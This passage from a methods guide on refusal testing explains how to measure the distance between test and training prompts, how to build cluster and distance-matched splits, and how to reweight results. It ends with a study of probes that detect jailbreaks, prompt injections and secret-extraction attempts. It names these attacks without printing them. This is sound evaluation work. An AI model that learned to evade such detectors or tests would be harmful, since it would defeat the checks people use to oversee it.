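If the nearest training prompt is at a distance of 22 from the test prompt and the farthest is at 28, the contrast is (28 − 22)/22 = 0.27, and a slight change to the embedding could make a different training prompt the nearest. The distance to the nearest prompt would barely change, but it would also be nearly the same for every test prompt.

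A related problem is that some points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) linked hubs to high dimensionality, and *GICDM* (2026) found them in real image embeddings. In its least affected image collection, the 1% of images that appeared most often among other images' five nearest neighbours appeared there more than four times as often as average, while 10% never appeared. In a refusal test, a single hub among the training prompts could be the nearest neighbour of hundreds of test prompts without resembling any of them. Counting how often each training prompt is the nearest neighbour would reveal such hubs.

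Real embeddings are less extreme than random points because their coordinates are far from independent. Liu and Shu embedded Reddit comments with the language model DeBERTa and found that ten directions accounted for 66% of the variation in its 768-dimensional embeddings. But this concentration can also make the embeddings of unrelated texts point in roughly the same direction. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 in DeBERTa, 0.52 in the sentence-embedding model BGE and 0.11 in another, mpnet. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 could therefore be near-copies if measured with mpnet but unrelated if measured with DeBERTa.

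### From many distances to one value

A tester can summarise a test prompt's distances from the training prompts in several ways, and these can rank the same test prompts in opposite orders. For example, a training set might consist of two points in a plane, (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with two test points, P at (3, 1) and Q at (0, 1). The centroid, or average, of the training points is (0, 0).

| Summary | P | Q | Nearer point |
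|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 3.16 | P |
| Mean of the two nearest neighbours | 3.54 | 3.16 | Q |
| Centroid | 3.16 | 1 | Q |

If the training points are burglary prompts and fraud prompts, P is a slightly unusual burglary prompt. Q is about neither, and it is close to the centroid only because the centroid falls in the empty space between the two groups. Nearest-neighbour distance is the natural choice if a test prompt should count as familiar whenever it resembles any training prompt. Its main weakness is that one stray or mislabelled training prompt can make a test prompt look familiar.

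Averaging over the k nearest neighbours reduces the influence of a single stray prompt. But if k is larger than the number of training prompts on a subject, the average includes prompts about other subjects, as happens to P when k is 2. Ievtushenko and colleagues found that their score fell steadily from 0.739 with one neighbour to 0.598 with 100. Centroid distance is quick to compute and makes most sense when the training set is a single compact group. Li and colleagues used it for narrow datasets, such as one containing only bad medical advice. It makes less sense for a refusal dataset that covers a dozen kinds of harm.

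These distances are hard to interpret without a scale. Wang and colleagues rescale theirs so that the nearest test prompt is at 0 and the farthest at 1. This preserves the order of the prompts, but 0.5 in one test set is not comparable with 0.5 in another. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, face a similar problem in environmental mapping, where models make predictions for places unlike those in their training data. They divide the nearest-neighbour distance by the average distance between training points. In the example that average is 6, so P scores 0.17 and Q scores 0.53. A score above 1 means that a point is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

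Another approach is to fix both ends of the distance scale with reference data. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trains models on images. It sets 0% at the centroid distance of held-out images from the training source and 100% at the centroid distance of unrelated photographs. Most of its test sets fell between 70% and 170%. One group scored 8%, and the researchers excluded it because 93% of its images had a near-copy in the training data. For a refusal test, randomly held-out safety prompts could set the 0% mark, and ordinary requests about cooking or travel could set the 100% mark.

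Other measures compare a whole test set with a whole training set. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function $k(x,y)$, called a kernel, that is larger for more similar embeddings. For training embeddings $x,x'$ and test embeddings $y,y'$, with $E$ standing for an average over pairs,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when prompts resemble others in their own set more than they resemble prompts in the other set. If the kernel is $x\cdot y$, MMD is the distance between the two centroids, so it would be zero for the training points above and a test set with every point at (0, 0), because both centroids are (0, 0). A common alternative kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2b^2)$, also detects differences in spread and clustering, but the result depends on the tester's choice of width $b$.

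Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For the test set of P and Q, the average is smallest when P moves to (3, 0) and Q moves to (−3, 0), which gives a distance of 2.08 from the training set.

Nearest-neighbour, k-neighbour and centroid distance all give a value per prompt. MMD and Wasserstein distance give one value per test set, so they can rank benchmarks by unfamiliarity but cannot show whether a model fails on the less familiar prompts within each. Even two random samples from the same source will have a Wasserstein distance above zero, so the tester should calculate that distance as a baseline. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) reports that Wasserstein distance strongly correlates with the accuracy of pretrained models. However, the researchers did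 not have the models' training data and instead compared two samples of the same dataset, so their result is weak evidence about distance between training and test data.

### Measuring before the training under test

A tester who measures distance using hidden states should take them from the model as it was immediately before the training under test, because fine-tuning changes hidden states as well as responses. For example, refusal training might move the hidden states of every prompt the model now refuses closer to those of the training prompts. Distances measured after training would then suggest that the model refuses these prompts because they are similar to the training data, when they look similar because the model has learned to refuse them. Distances measured before training cannot be a result of it, and the tester can use them to make predictions before training starts.

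Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both measured distance using the model before fine-tuning. Measuring at this stage gives each prompt the same distance in every run that starts from the same model, so the tester can compare different training settings. It isn't clear that it also makes the distances more sensitive. In the CodeBERT experiment, the best scores were nearly the same, at 0.739 before fine-tuning and 0.735 after.

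If a model has already had safety training, its hidden states may group together prompts that it refuses, so distance could partly reflect that training. The tester can repeat the analysis with a separate sentence-embedding model, which the safety training did not affect.

### Length, language and format

The distance between two prompts depends on every difference the embedding captures, and the largest differences may be ones the tester doesn't care about. Liu and Shu isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 in DeBERTa, and from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE. In mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend. On Stack Exchange answers, similarity barely changed with length in BGE and fell in mpnet up to about 40 words,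 so a tester can't assume the direction of the effect.

In a refusal test that used DeBERTa, a long jailbreak would look close to every long training prompt, whatever it asked for. If long prompts were also easier or harder to refuse, refusal would appear to depend on distance when it really depended on length.

Some embeddings are less sensitive to length. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested 4,410 paraphrases and found that the correlations between relative length and individual embedding coordinates were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Length would then explain about 4% of the variation in a typical coordinate. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that embeddings often become uninformative because they average over text whose meaning changes, rather than because the text is long. If so, jailbreaks that wrap a request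 in a long story are especially likely to have uninformative embeddings, because they combine two subjects.

Differences in language can similarly hide differences in topic. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) translated English forum posts into other languages and compared the token frequencies in each version with those in a mostly English pretraining collection. The English posts were by far the closest, but all the translations were so far away that the measure could not reliably rank them. A tester who mixed English and Yoruba prompts might find that the distances formed two clusters, one per language, with topic making little difference within either.

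A prompt's format also affects its measured distance from the training data. Li and colleagues' three training sets of bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports, lay close together despite their different subjects, while their set of insecure code lay far away. Open-ended test prompts, such as requests for recommendations, were also closer to the advice sets than prompts with a fixed answer, such as requests for a translation, so distance from the medical set partly measured whether a prompt invited advice. Even a trivial edit can matter. In four models, adding random tokens to the end of eight questions hardly changed their meaning but produced 31% to 64% of the measured variance in hidden states.

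### Checking what a distance captures

A tester should start by reading about 20 test prompts from each of the nearest, middle and farthest parts of the range, each beside its nearest training prompt. This takes perhaps an hour. The measure is working as intended if the near pairs share a kind of harm, but not if they share only a role-play opening or a bulleted layout.

Reading can also reveal pairs that are close but call for different responses. Ievtushenko and colleagues worked with flawed functions and their repaired versions, which have nearly the same text but opposite labels. A fine-tuned classifier did better on the code farthest from the training data than on some closer code. It correctly labelled 57.4% of the samples of recently disclosed flaws, which were at a distance of 0.71, but only 51.7% of the code from new software projects, which was at about 0.65.

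The next check is to repeat the analysis with other measures, such as word overlap and a second embedding model. Yauney and colleagues calculated several measures of similarity between pretraining data and a set of benchmark tasks, based on word frequencies, embeddings and perplexity. They found no significant correlations among the measures, though with so few tasks they could have missed moderate ones. Even so, in one of their two pretraining collections, the correlation between two measures computed from the same embeddings was negative (−0.48). In Wang and colleagues' refusal experiment, the strength of the evidence depended heavily on which of three hidden-state vectors they used. A result that appears with only one measure may still be real, but the claim should then name that measure instead of referring to distance in general.

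How widely the distances vary also matters, because a test set with only small distances can't show whether performance falls at greater ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), on models that write short programs, measured how much each test program differed in text and in behaviour from its nearest training program. In the test set for its most diverse training data, all the distances were small, and they were practically the same for solved and unsolved problems.

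Finally, the tester can regress distance on length and format. For test prompt $i$ with distance $z_i$, length $L_i$ in tokens, and $F_i$ equal to 1 if the prompt uses role-play and 0 otherwise, the model is

$$z_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\log L_i+\beta_2F_i+\varepsilon_i$$

with further terms for language or other formats if the test set varies in them. If these features explain 70% of the variation in distance, then distance is mostly another name for them. The tester can check whether the remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, still predicts refusal.

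A regression like this can miss a curved relationship between length and similarity. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding, similarity in DeBERTa was 0.34 at ten words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150, and a straight line through those values would be almost flat. Comparing prompts only with others of similar length avoids the problem. So does a placebo test, in which the tester replaces each prompt with a random one of the same length and repeats the calculation. Liu and Shu ran this test on an apparent rise in similarity among conservative Reddit users relative to liberal ones, and the random comments reproduced 81% of it.

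Controlling for prompt length and format can also hide a real effect of distance from the training data. If the unfamiliar prompts that matter most are long role-play jailbreaks, their length and format are part of what makes them unfamiliar. A tester who controls for both may then find no effect of distance, even though the model fails on those prompts. Reporting results with and without the adjustment lets readers see how much the findings depend on it.

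## Splitting prompts by cluster or by distance

Testers can keep near-copies of training prompts out of the test set by measuring how far apart prompts are. One method groups similar prompts into clusters and puts each cluster entirely in the training set or the test set. Another searches for a split whose test prompts lie at chosen distances from the training prompts. With either method, the tester still has to decide how far away the test prompts should be. The most developed answers come from environmental mapping, where researchers try to match the distances between test and training data to those expected when the model is used.

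### Building a cluster split

A cluster split takes seven steps:

1. Remove duplicate prompts, including copies that differ only in spacing or punctuation.
2. Embed the remaining prompts with a model that has not had the training under test.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means or another clustering algorithm.
4. Assign whole clusters to training or test.
5. Adjust the assignment until both sides have about the same proportion of harmful prompts.
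6. Measure the distance from each test prompt to its nearest training prompt, and look for pairs that are still too close.
7. Repeat with other random seeds and other numbers of clusters.

Exact copies of a prompt always fall in the same cluster, so they can't leak across the split. But they pull the cluster's centre towards themselves and make the test set look larger than it is. Refusal datasets may pair a harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, and the tester should treat such a pair as a unit. Ievtushenko and colleagues did this with pairs of flawed and repaired functions, always putting both in the same set and discarding both if either duplicated code already in the collection. This and other cleaning reduced 12,190 pairs to 8,065.

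The clusters depend on which part of the text the tester embeds. Ievtushenko and colleagues clustered only the lines that each repair changed, because clusters of whole functions would mostly have reflected each project's coding style. A tester with a collection of jailbreaks could remove the role-play and cluster the underlying requests to test whether refusal generalises to new requests, or cluster the role-play to test whether refusal generalises to new kinds of role-play.

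The number of clusters affects how strict the test is. With five clusters, the test set might contain everything about weapons, but with 500 it might contain one kind of pipe bomb while a very similar kind stays in training. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025), which studies models that predict the attributes of concepts, compares several ways of grouping those concepts. Linking only concepts with similar embeddings left many ungrouped, so related concepts could still end up on opposite sides of the split. K-means put every concept in a group, and the study's measure of leakage never rose much above 0.3 for any number of clusters (k) from 10 to 400. Refusal prompts may be more sensitive to k, so the tester should try several values.

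Clusters vary in size, so a fifth of the clusters may not contain a fifth of the prompts. For *SafeBench-Seq* (2025), a test of software that screens for hazardous proteins, researchers sorted 854 proteins into 597 clusters. They labelled each cluster hazardous or benign according to the majority of its proteins, then put 80% of the clusters in the training set, keeping the same mix of labels in the training and test sets. The training set ended up with 83% of the proteins, which is close enough to 80%, but a few very large clusters could have made the gap much bigger.

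In a refusal test, the balance of harmful and harmless prompts matters mainly in the training set. Testers calculate refusal rates separately for the two kinds of prompt, so the mix in the test set doesn't bias either rate, although having few harmless prompts makes the estimate of over-refusal imprecise. But a training set with an unusually high share of harmful prompts could make the model more inclined to refuse everything, and the tester might mistake this for an effect of unfamiliar prompts.

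Keeping clusters whole does not guarantee a gap between training and test, because prompts on either side of a cluster border can be very close. *EMBGuard* (2026), which develops safety filters for robots, checks for such pairs by comparing each test scenario with every training scenario and recording the highest cosine similarity. Only 10.20% of the held-out scenarios reached 0.85, but 95.65% did when single components of the scenarios were compared instead, so most of the test consisted of familiar parts in new combinations. If some pairs are too close, the tester can delete the training prompts involved, which shrinks the training set but leaves the test set intact.

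The last step shows how much the score depends on which subjects are held out. The tester should also train more than once on the same split, since results can vary between runs on the same data.

### Two algorithms for choosing the test clusters

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, proposed two algorithms that assign clusters while keeping the classes balanced. In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 prompts, of which 400 are harmful and 600 harmless, and wants a tenth of them for the test set. The target is therefore 40 harmful and 60 harmless prompts. K-means has produced six clusters:

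| Cluster | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 25 | 35 |
| Poisoning | 15 | 25 |
| Weapons | 110 | 90 |
| Fraud | 95 | 130 |
| Hacking | 120 | 180 |
| Drugs | 35 | 140 |

SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT selects whole clusters whose counts add up to the target. Burglary and poisoning together match it exactly, since 25 + 15 = 40 and 35 + 25 = 60. Real clusters rarely match exactly, so the algorithm tries every number of clusters from 3 to 50 and keeps the closest match, using as few clusters as possible. If it still misses the target, it fills the remaining places from another cluster, chosen at random. The algorithm does not take into account where the clusters lie, so the test set may consist of several scattered groups, each surrounded by training prompts.

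CLOSEST-SPLIT is designed to maximise the distance between the training and test sets. It starts the test set with the cluster whose centroid is farthest from the others, skipping any cluster too large for the test set. It then adds neighbouring clusters while they fit, so that the test set forms a single region. Finally, it fills the remaining places with the individual examples nearest to the test centroids.

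Suppose poisoning is the farthest cluster that fits. If burglary is its nearest neighbour, CLOSEST-SPLIT produces the same test set as SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT. But if weapons is nearer, its 200 prompts don't fit, and the algorithm has to pick 25 harmful and 35 harmless prompts one by one. This divides clusters between the training and test sets and can separate siblings. To limit this, the algorithm tries 3 to 50 clusters and keeps the number that requires the fewest individual picks.

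Züfle and colleagues tested the algorithms on hate-speech detection, using four small language models that were already a few years old. The models labelled posts and did not converse or refuse anything, so the results are a precedent for refusal testing and not evidence about refusal. One dataset contained 22,317 Reddit comments, 23.5% of them hateful. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged comments that are hateful) with recall R (the share of hateful comments that the model flags):

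$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

All four models scored about 82 out of 100 on random splits, but mostly between 0 and 25 on CLOSEST-SPLIT. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT also lowered scores, but the size of the drop varied greatly with the clustering seed. On a second dataset, of Twitter and Gab posts, the models scored at or below chance on CLOSEST-SPLIT.

A collapse like this could happen simply because removing a whole region leaves too little data to learn the task from. To check, Züfle and colleagues set aside a tenth of the Twitter and Gab data before splitting the rest. Models trained on the CLOSEST-SPLIT training set did about as well on these posts as models trained on a random split, so their training data were adequate for ordinary posts. The researchers had also used the set-aside posts to choose training settings for the models that supplied the embeddings, which slightly weakens the check.

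Splits made with one model's embeddings were also hard for the other three, though slightly less so. Testers comparing several similar models may therefore need only one split.

The researchers also looked for a visible property that would explain why some splits were harder than others. On the Twitter and Gab data, F1 dropped more when the training and test sets shared fewer words (a correlation of −0.51) and when the test set had more rare words (0.44). Neither correlation was significant on Reddit. In both datasets, splits were harder when they left more categories of hate keywords under-represented in training, but this accounted for only about 22% and 10% of the variation (correlations of 0.47 and 0.32). A tester could not have built equally hard splits by counting words or keywords.

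These results are less relevant to a refusal test that measures distance before training, because the embeddings came from models that the researchers had already fine-tuned to detect hate speech. The splits' difficulty depended heavily on this fine-tuning, which made the embeddings partly reflect the labels. In one plotted split, the test set was a mixed cluster between the hateful and normal regions, so some of its posts may have been ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. Splits based on embeddings from before the training under test will probably produce smaller drops.

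### Withholding projects, dates and patterns in layers

A tester can also hold out several kinds of unfamiliar input at once, provided each has its own group. Ievtushenko and colleagues first withheld entire software projects, such as PostgreSQL, then any remaining flaws disclosed in 2024, and then whole clusters of similar repairs from what was left. They added two familiar groups for comparison, a random sample and a set of new examples from repair clusters that also appeared in training. The five groups totalled 845 pairs and gave five separate scores for one trained model.

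Withholding in this order puts every pair in exactly one group, but it doesn't fully separate the causes. Code from a withheld project can also have a 2024 flaw or an unusual repair, so the project group may combine several kinds of unfamiliarity. The last group, unseen repairs, contains only projects and dates that the training set covers.

The fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier labelled both functions correctly in 39.5% of the familiar pairs, but in only 22.5% of pairs with unseen repairs, 19.8% with later flaws and 18.9% from new projects. The last three figures are below the 25% expected from independent guesses, and the researchers conclude that the model systematically misjudges repairs in unfamiliar code. A simpler explanation is that it often fails to detect the repair, so it gives both functions the same label and gets exactly one right. Its accuracy in each group implies that it did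 this in about 66% of the pairs from new projects and 75% of those with later flaws. Refusal tests with matched harmful and harmless prompts can use the same calculation to detect a model that responds only to the topic.

The researchers then ranked the test functions by distance to the nearest training function, using whitened embeddings, and divided the ranking into ten equal bins. From the nearest bin to the farthest, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 47.9%, and the share of repaired functions that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. But distance predicted individual errors poorly. A randomly chosen error was farther from the training data than a randomly chosen correct answer only 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

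The pattern was weaker for a second model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, and distance ranked its errors correctly 55.6% of the time. The first analysis used the fine-tuned classifier's own embeddings, while the second used those of the original CodeBERT, so the steeper decline in the first may partly reflect what the classifier had learned about the labels. Distance still provided a warning that Qwen2.5-Coder's own confidence did not, since that fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78 on average.

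The classifier's accuracy also depended on the kind of flaw. It was 72.2% on out-of-bounds writes and 54.2% on use-after-free errors, although these two common memory errors were almost the same average distance from the training data (0.546 and 0.566). Refusal could vary in the same way between fraud and self-harm, for example, so a tester should compare near and far prompts within each kind of harm.

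Someone testing refusals could copy the layered design by withholding one whole dataset, then prompts written after a certain date, then clusters of requests. Leave-one-source-out testing extends the first layer by withholding each dataset in turn.

### Matching the distances expected in use

Suppose a researcher has pollution readings from 500 places, most of them in cities, and trains a model to map a whole country. Randomly chosen test sites lie close to training sites, so the model looks more accurate than it will be in the countryside. Holding out large blocks of the country may put the test sites farther from the training sites than most of the map is, which makes the model look less accurate than it will be.

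The ideal is to measure a random sample of the places on the map. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) argues that such a sample gives a valid estimate without adjusting for the similarity of nearby places. According to Nowosad and Meyer (2026), researchers broadly agree on this ideal but not on what to do when no such sample exists.

For refusal, the equivalent is a random sample of real users' prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding 200 harmful prompts means checking about 200,000. A developer also has no real users' prompts to sample before release.

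Nearest-neighbour distance matching is a substitute for that sample. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, describe a version that works with large datasets. Let $G_{\text{use}}(r)$ be the share of places on the map that have a training site within distance $r$, and $G_{\text{test}}(r)$ the share of test sites that do. The mismatch between them is

$$W=\int \left|G_{\text{test}}(r)-G_{\text{use}}(r)\right|\,dr$$

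This is the Wasserstein distance again, now applied to two lists of distances instead of two sets of embeddings. For lists of equal length, the tester can calculate it by sorting both and averaging the differences between corresponding entries. If four prompts expected in use lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from their nearest training prompts, three possible splits compare as follows:

| Split | Distances of test prompts | Mismatch W |
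|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Moderate cluster split | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Farthest clusters | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.35 |

In this example, the farthest clusters are a worse guide to performance in use than a random split.

Linnenbrink and colleagues use the measure in cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and holds out each fold in turn. Their algorithm uses random folds if the training sites are no more tightly clustered than the map requires. Otherwise it groups the sites into clusters and merges the clusters into folds, repeating this for up to 100 different numbers of clusters, and selects the arrangement with the smallest W. Fewer clusters generally mean longer distances between test and training sites. The search only compares distances, so it needs no model training.

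They tested the method in simulations where they knew the true value at every point on the map. With clustered training sites, random folds underestimated the model's error, while purely spatial folds usually overestimated it. Distance matching gave reasonably accurate estimates for all five arrangements of sites. In the first simulation, differences in W explained at least 60% of the variation in the size of the estimates' errors. In a second simulation, which covered Europe, differences in W explained only 28%, and distance matching underestimated the model's error when the sites were very tightly clustered.

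The choice of folds can greatly change a reported score. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) maps plant diversity in South America from a small number of clustered surveys. Its model explained 71% of the variation in diversity under random folds and 47% under matched folds. The lower figure is probably more realistic, but nobody has surveyed the whole continent to confirm this.

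Drug discovery offers a closer precedent for prompts, because researchers have to define similarity between molecules, as they do between texts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms*, studied models that predict how strongly a molecule acts on a protein. In a random split of 4,361 molecules, the best model had an average error of 0.60. For test molecules less than 1/3 similar to any training molecule, the error was 1.30. These made up only 16 of the 873 test molecules, so they hardly affected the average.

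Zhang and colleagues chose the distribution of similarities in advance and searched for a split that produces it. The search is difficult because moving one molecule into the test set removes it from training, which can change the similarity score of every other test molecule. Trying every split is impossible, so their method temporarily lets each molecule belong partly to both sets. It then gradually adjusts the shares to fit the target, with a penalty that pushes each share towards 0 or 1. The fit is approximate, and when they set a maximum similarity of 0.4, 86% of test molecules met it.

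They also built a "mimic split", which copies the similarities between the available data and an outside collection. Of the splits they compared, this one gave test scores closest to the models' scores on the outside data. It also led to the best choice of training settings for all five models they tried.

### Where a test result stops applying

Even a well-matched test covers a limited range of distances. Meyer and Pebesma define a model's area of applicability as the region where its measured error should hold on average. They use the scaled nearest-neighbour distance described earlier, giving more weight to the input variables that most affect the model's predictions. They calculate this distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour in another fold, and set the area's limit at the value that 95% of the points fall below.

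In 972 simulations with randomly placed training sites, the average difference between the measured and actual error inside the limit was 0.002, for a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1. Outside the limit, the actual error was considerably higher.

For refusal, a tester could record the distance below which 95% of the held-out prompts fall. If that distance is 0.6 and users begin sending prompts at 0.9, the measured refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model will handle those prompts. The rate also doesn't guarantee success on any particular prompt within the limit. The vulnerability classifier's accuracy, for example, differed by 18 points between two kinds of flaw at almost the same distance.

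### Reweighting the results

When the available prompts can't produce a well-matched split, the tester can correct the score afterwards. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, call their method target-weighted cross-validation. It gives each test case $i$ a weight $w_i$ and estimates the error in use as

$$\hat R=\sum_i w_iL_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i\,g(T_i)=m,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

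Here $L_i$ is the error on case $i$. In a refusal test it could be 1 if the model complies with a harmful request and 0 if it refuses. The function $g(T_i)$ records which categories the case belongs to, such as a band of distances, and $m$ contains the share of each category expected in use. In an invented test with 500 harmful prompts, the figures might be:

| Distance band | Test prompts | Expected share in use | Failure rate |
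|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 300 | 20% | 2% |
| Middle | 150 | 30% | 10% |
| Far | 50 | 50% | 30% |

The ordinary failure rate is 7.2%, because most of the test prompts are near the training data. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 18.4%. This estimate is less precise, since half of the weight falls on only 50 prompts. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is a common measure of this loss of precision, and here it is about 174 instead of 500.

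The method can match several features at once, such as distance, language and prompt length. It matches the overall share of each feature but not every combination, because matching every combination would leave too few prompts in each category.

Brenning and Suesse compared target weighting with other methods in simulations with 200 measurement sites. Weighting by distance alone, like distance matching, removed the bias when the sites were clustered, but not when they over-represented one kind of environment. Target weighting was nearly unbiased in both cases, as was an established alternative that estimates the weights with a statistical model. Both methods needed test cases that covered the full range of conditions on the map.

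The researchers also mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Target weighting typically gave error estimates 15% to 35% lower than unweighted methods, because pollution varies more in cities and most of the map is rural. Matching a test to expected use can therefore lower a model's estimated error as well as raise it. The weighting also reduced the effective sample size to 63.

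### Applying distance matching to prompts

No published safety study appears to have matched the distances in a refusal test to those expected in use. *EMBGuard* measured similarity only to check a split it had already made. Researchers who graded a panel of 2,999 prompts by distance, to study refusal after fine-tuning, did not try to reproduce the distances in real use either.

To try this, a tester would start with a sample of the prompts the model is likely to receive, perhaps from a pilot or from an earlier model's users. The tester would measure the distance from each one to the nearest prompt in the safety training data, treating harmful and harmless prompts separately. The next step would be to generate perhaps 100 cluster splits, with different seeds and numbers of clusters, and select the one with the smallest W. This takes little compute because it requires only embeddings. After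 training on the chosen split, the tester could weight the results to correct any remaining mismatch, and report the distance beyond which the results no longer apply.

The method may work less well for prompts than for maps, because the distance between two prompts, unlike the distance between two towns, depends on the embedding. When Brenning and Suesse matched distances between environmental conditions instead of locations, which is more like comparing embeddings, the estimates were biased whenever the sites weren't randomly placed. They describe that version as experimental.

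The expected prompts may also change. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that their estimate holds only while the area to be mapped stays the same. If a chatbot's users start asking about a new drug, or copying a jailbreak that appeared the day before, the tester would have to measure the distances again.

Another limit is that each split requires refitting the model. Brenning and Suesse created 500 test cases per simulated dataset by repeatedly leaving out a site and its neighbours and refitting. That is practical for a small statistical model, but a tester fine-tuning a language model may only be able to run a few splits.

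### Using the farthest split as a stress test

A split that maximises distance can be harder than anything the model will face in use. *DQI* (2020), which proposes measures of data quality, treats very high similarity between training and test data as leakage and very low similarity as unnecessary difficulty. Züfle and colleagues acknowledge that their own splits probably underestimate real-world performance and advise against using them to represent it. The farthest cluster may also consist of oddities such as garbled text or mislabelled prompts. A developer would normally train the released model on all the available data, including the prompts withheld for the test.

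These are good reasons not to report the score on a farthest split as the expected failure rate, but they are weaker reasons not to run the test, because average performance is not the only concern. Suppose prompts in the far band make up 1% of expected use, and the model complies with 30% of the harmful ones. These failures add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so they would barely affect the score on a test matched to expected use. Yet the far band might include the most dangerous requests, and an attacker who discovers the weakness can send only prompts of that kind.

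A stress test is more informative when the model passes than when it fails. If the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts in the farthest clusters and still answers the harmless ones, that is good evidence that the behaviour extends at least that far in the directions those clusters represent. If it fails, the tester still has to find out why, because the prompts may be unfamiliar, ambiguous, mislabelled or hard.

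To check whether distance explains a low score on the farthest clusters, the tester can move a random half of those clusters into the training set, keeping siblings together, and remove the same number of other prompts to keep its size constant. The tester then retrains the model and scores it on the other half. If refusal rises from 40% to 90%, the model could learn the correct response but had not generalised to it from the original training data. If refusal stays near 40%, distance was probably not the main problem, and the tester should recheck the labels before drawing any conclusion about generalisation.

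## Holding out whole datasets, harm categories or attack types

Many prompts are labelled by source dataset, type of harm or jailbreak technique. Testers can keep every prompt with a given label out of training, without using embeddings. Readers can then see how the test differs from training, which is often hard with clusters. But the held-out prompts may still closely resemble training prompts, and each kind of split leaves some similarities in place.

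| Held out | What is new in the test | What may still be familiar | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Authors, style, format and method of collection | The harms and the attack techniques | The model will receive prompts from sources its developer didn't collect |
| A harm category | The subject of the request | Style, format and attack techniques | New kinds of harm are likely to appear |
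| An attack type | The way the request is disguised | The underlying request | New jailbreaks are likely to appear |

Most published studies that hold out whole datasets, harm categories or attack types test separate classifiers that label prompts as malicious or harmless. They don't test whether a language model refuses, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

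In leave-one-source-out testing, the tester trains a model on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Because each repetition requires training a new model, researchers have mostly used this method on probes, which take minutes to train. A probe is a simple classifier that computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ from a model's hidden state $h$, where training sets the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$.

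For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary emails and instructions. The main probe used the final-layer hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, then held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

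The main measure was AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_{\text{mal}}>s_{\text{harmless}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{mal}}=s_{\text{harmless}})$$

If two malicious prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four malicious-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold above which the probe flags a prompt, so a probe with a perfect AUC can still miss every attack if its threshold is too high.

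The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation with random folds and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. It fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out, so the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% with random folds to 8.8%. Fomin found gaps in all four models tested, from 8.0 points in Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 in Qwen-3.5-2B.

Part of this gap may come from how the scores were combined. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so AUC can't be calculated for each of them separately, and the 0.912 is calculated from the pooled scores of 17 different probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even if each ranks prompts well. The best threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

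### Learning the dataset instead of the danger

When a dataset is entirely malicious, a probe can label its prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. One of Fomin's datasets, Mosscap, contains about 10,000 attempts to extract a secret password, all with the same opening instruction telling the model to keep the password secret. A probe that treated this instruction as a sign of malice would label all of Mosscap correctly, but would also flag an innocent question to any system with the same instruction. The actual probe labelled 99.5% of Mosscap's test prompts correctly when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts, and 79.4% when it had not.

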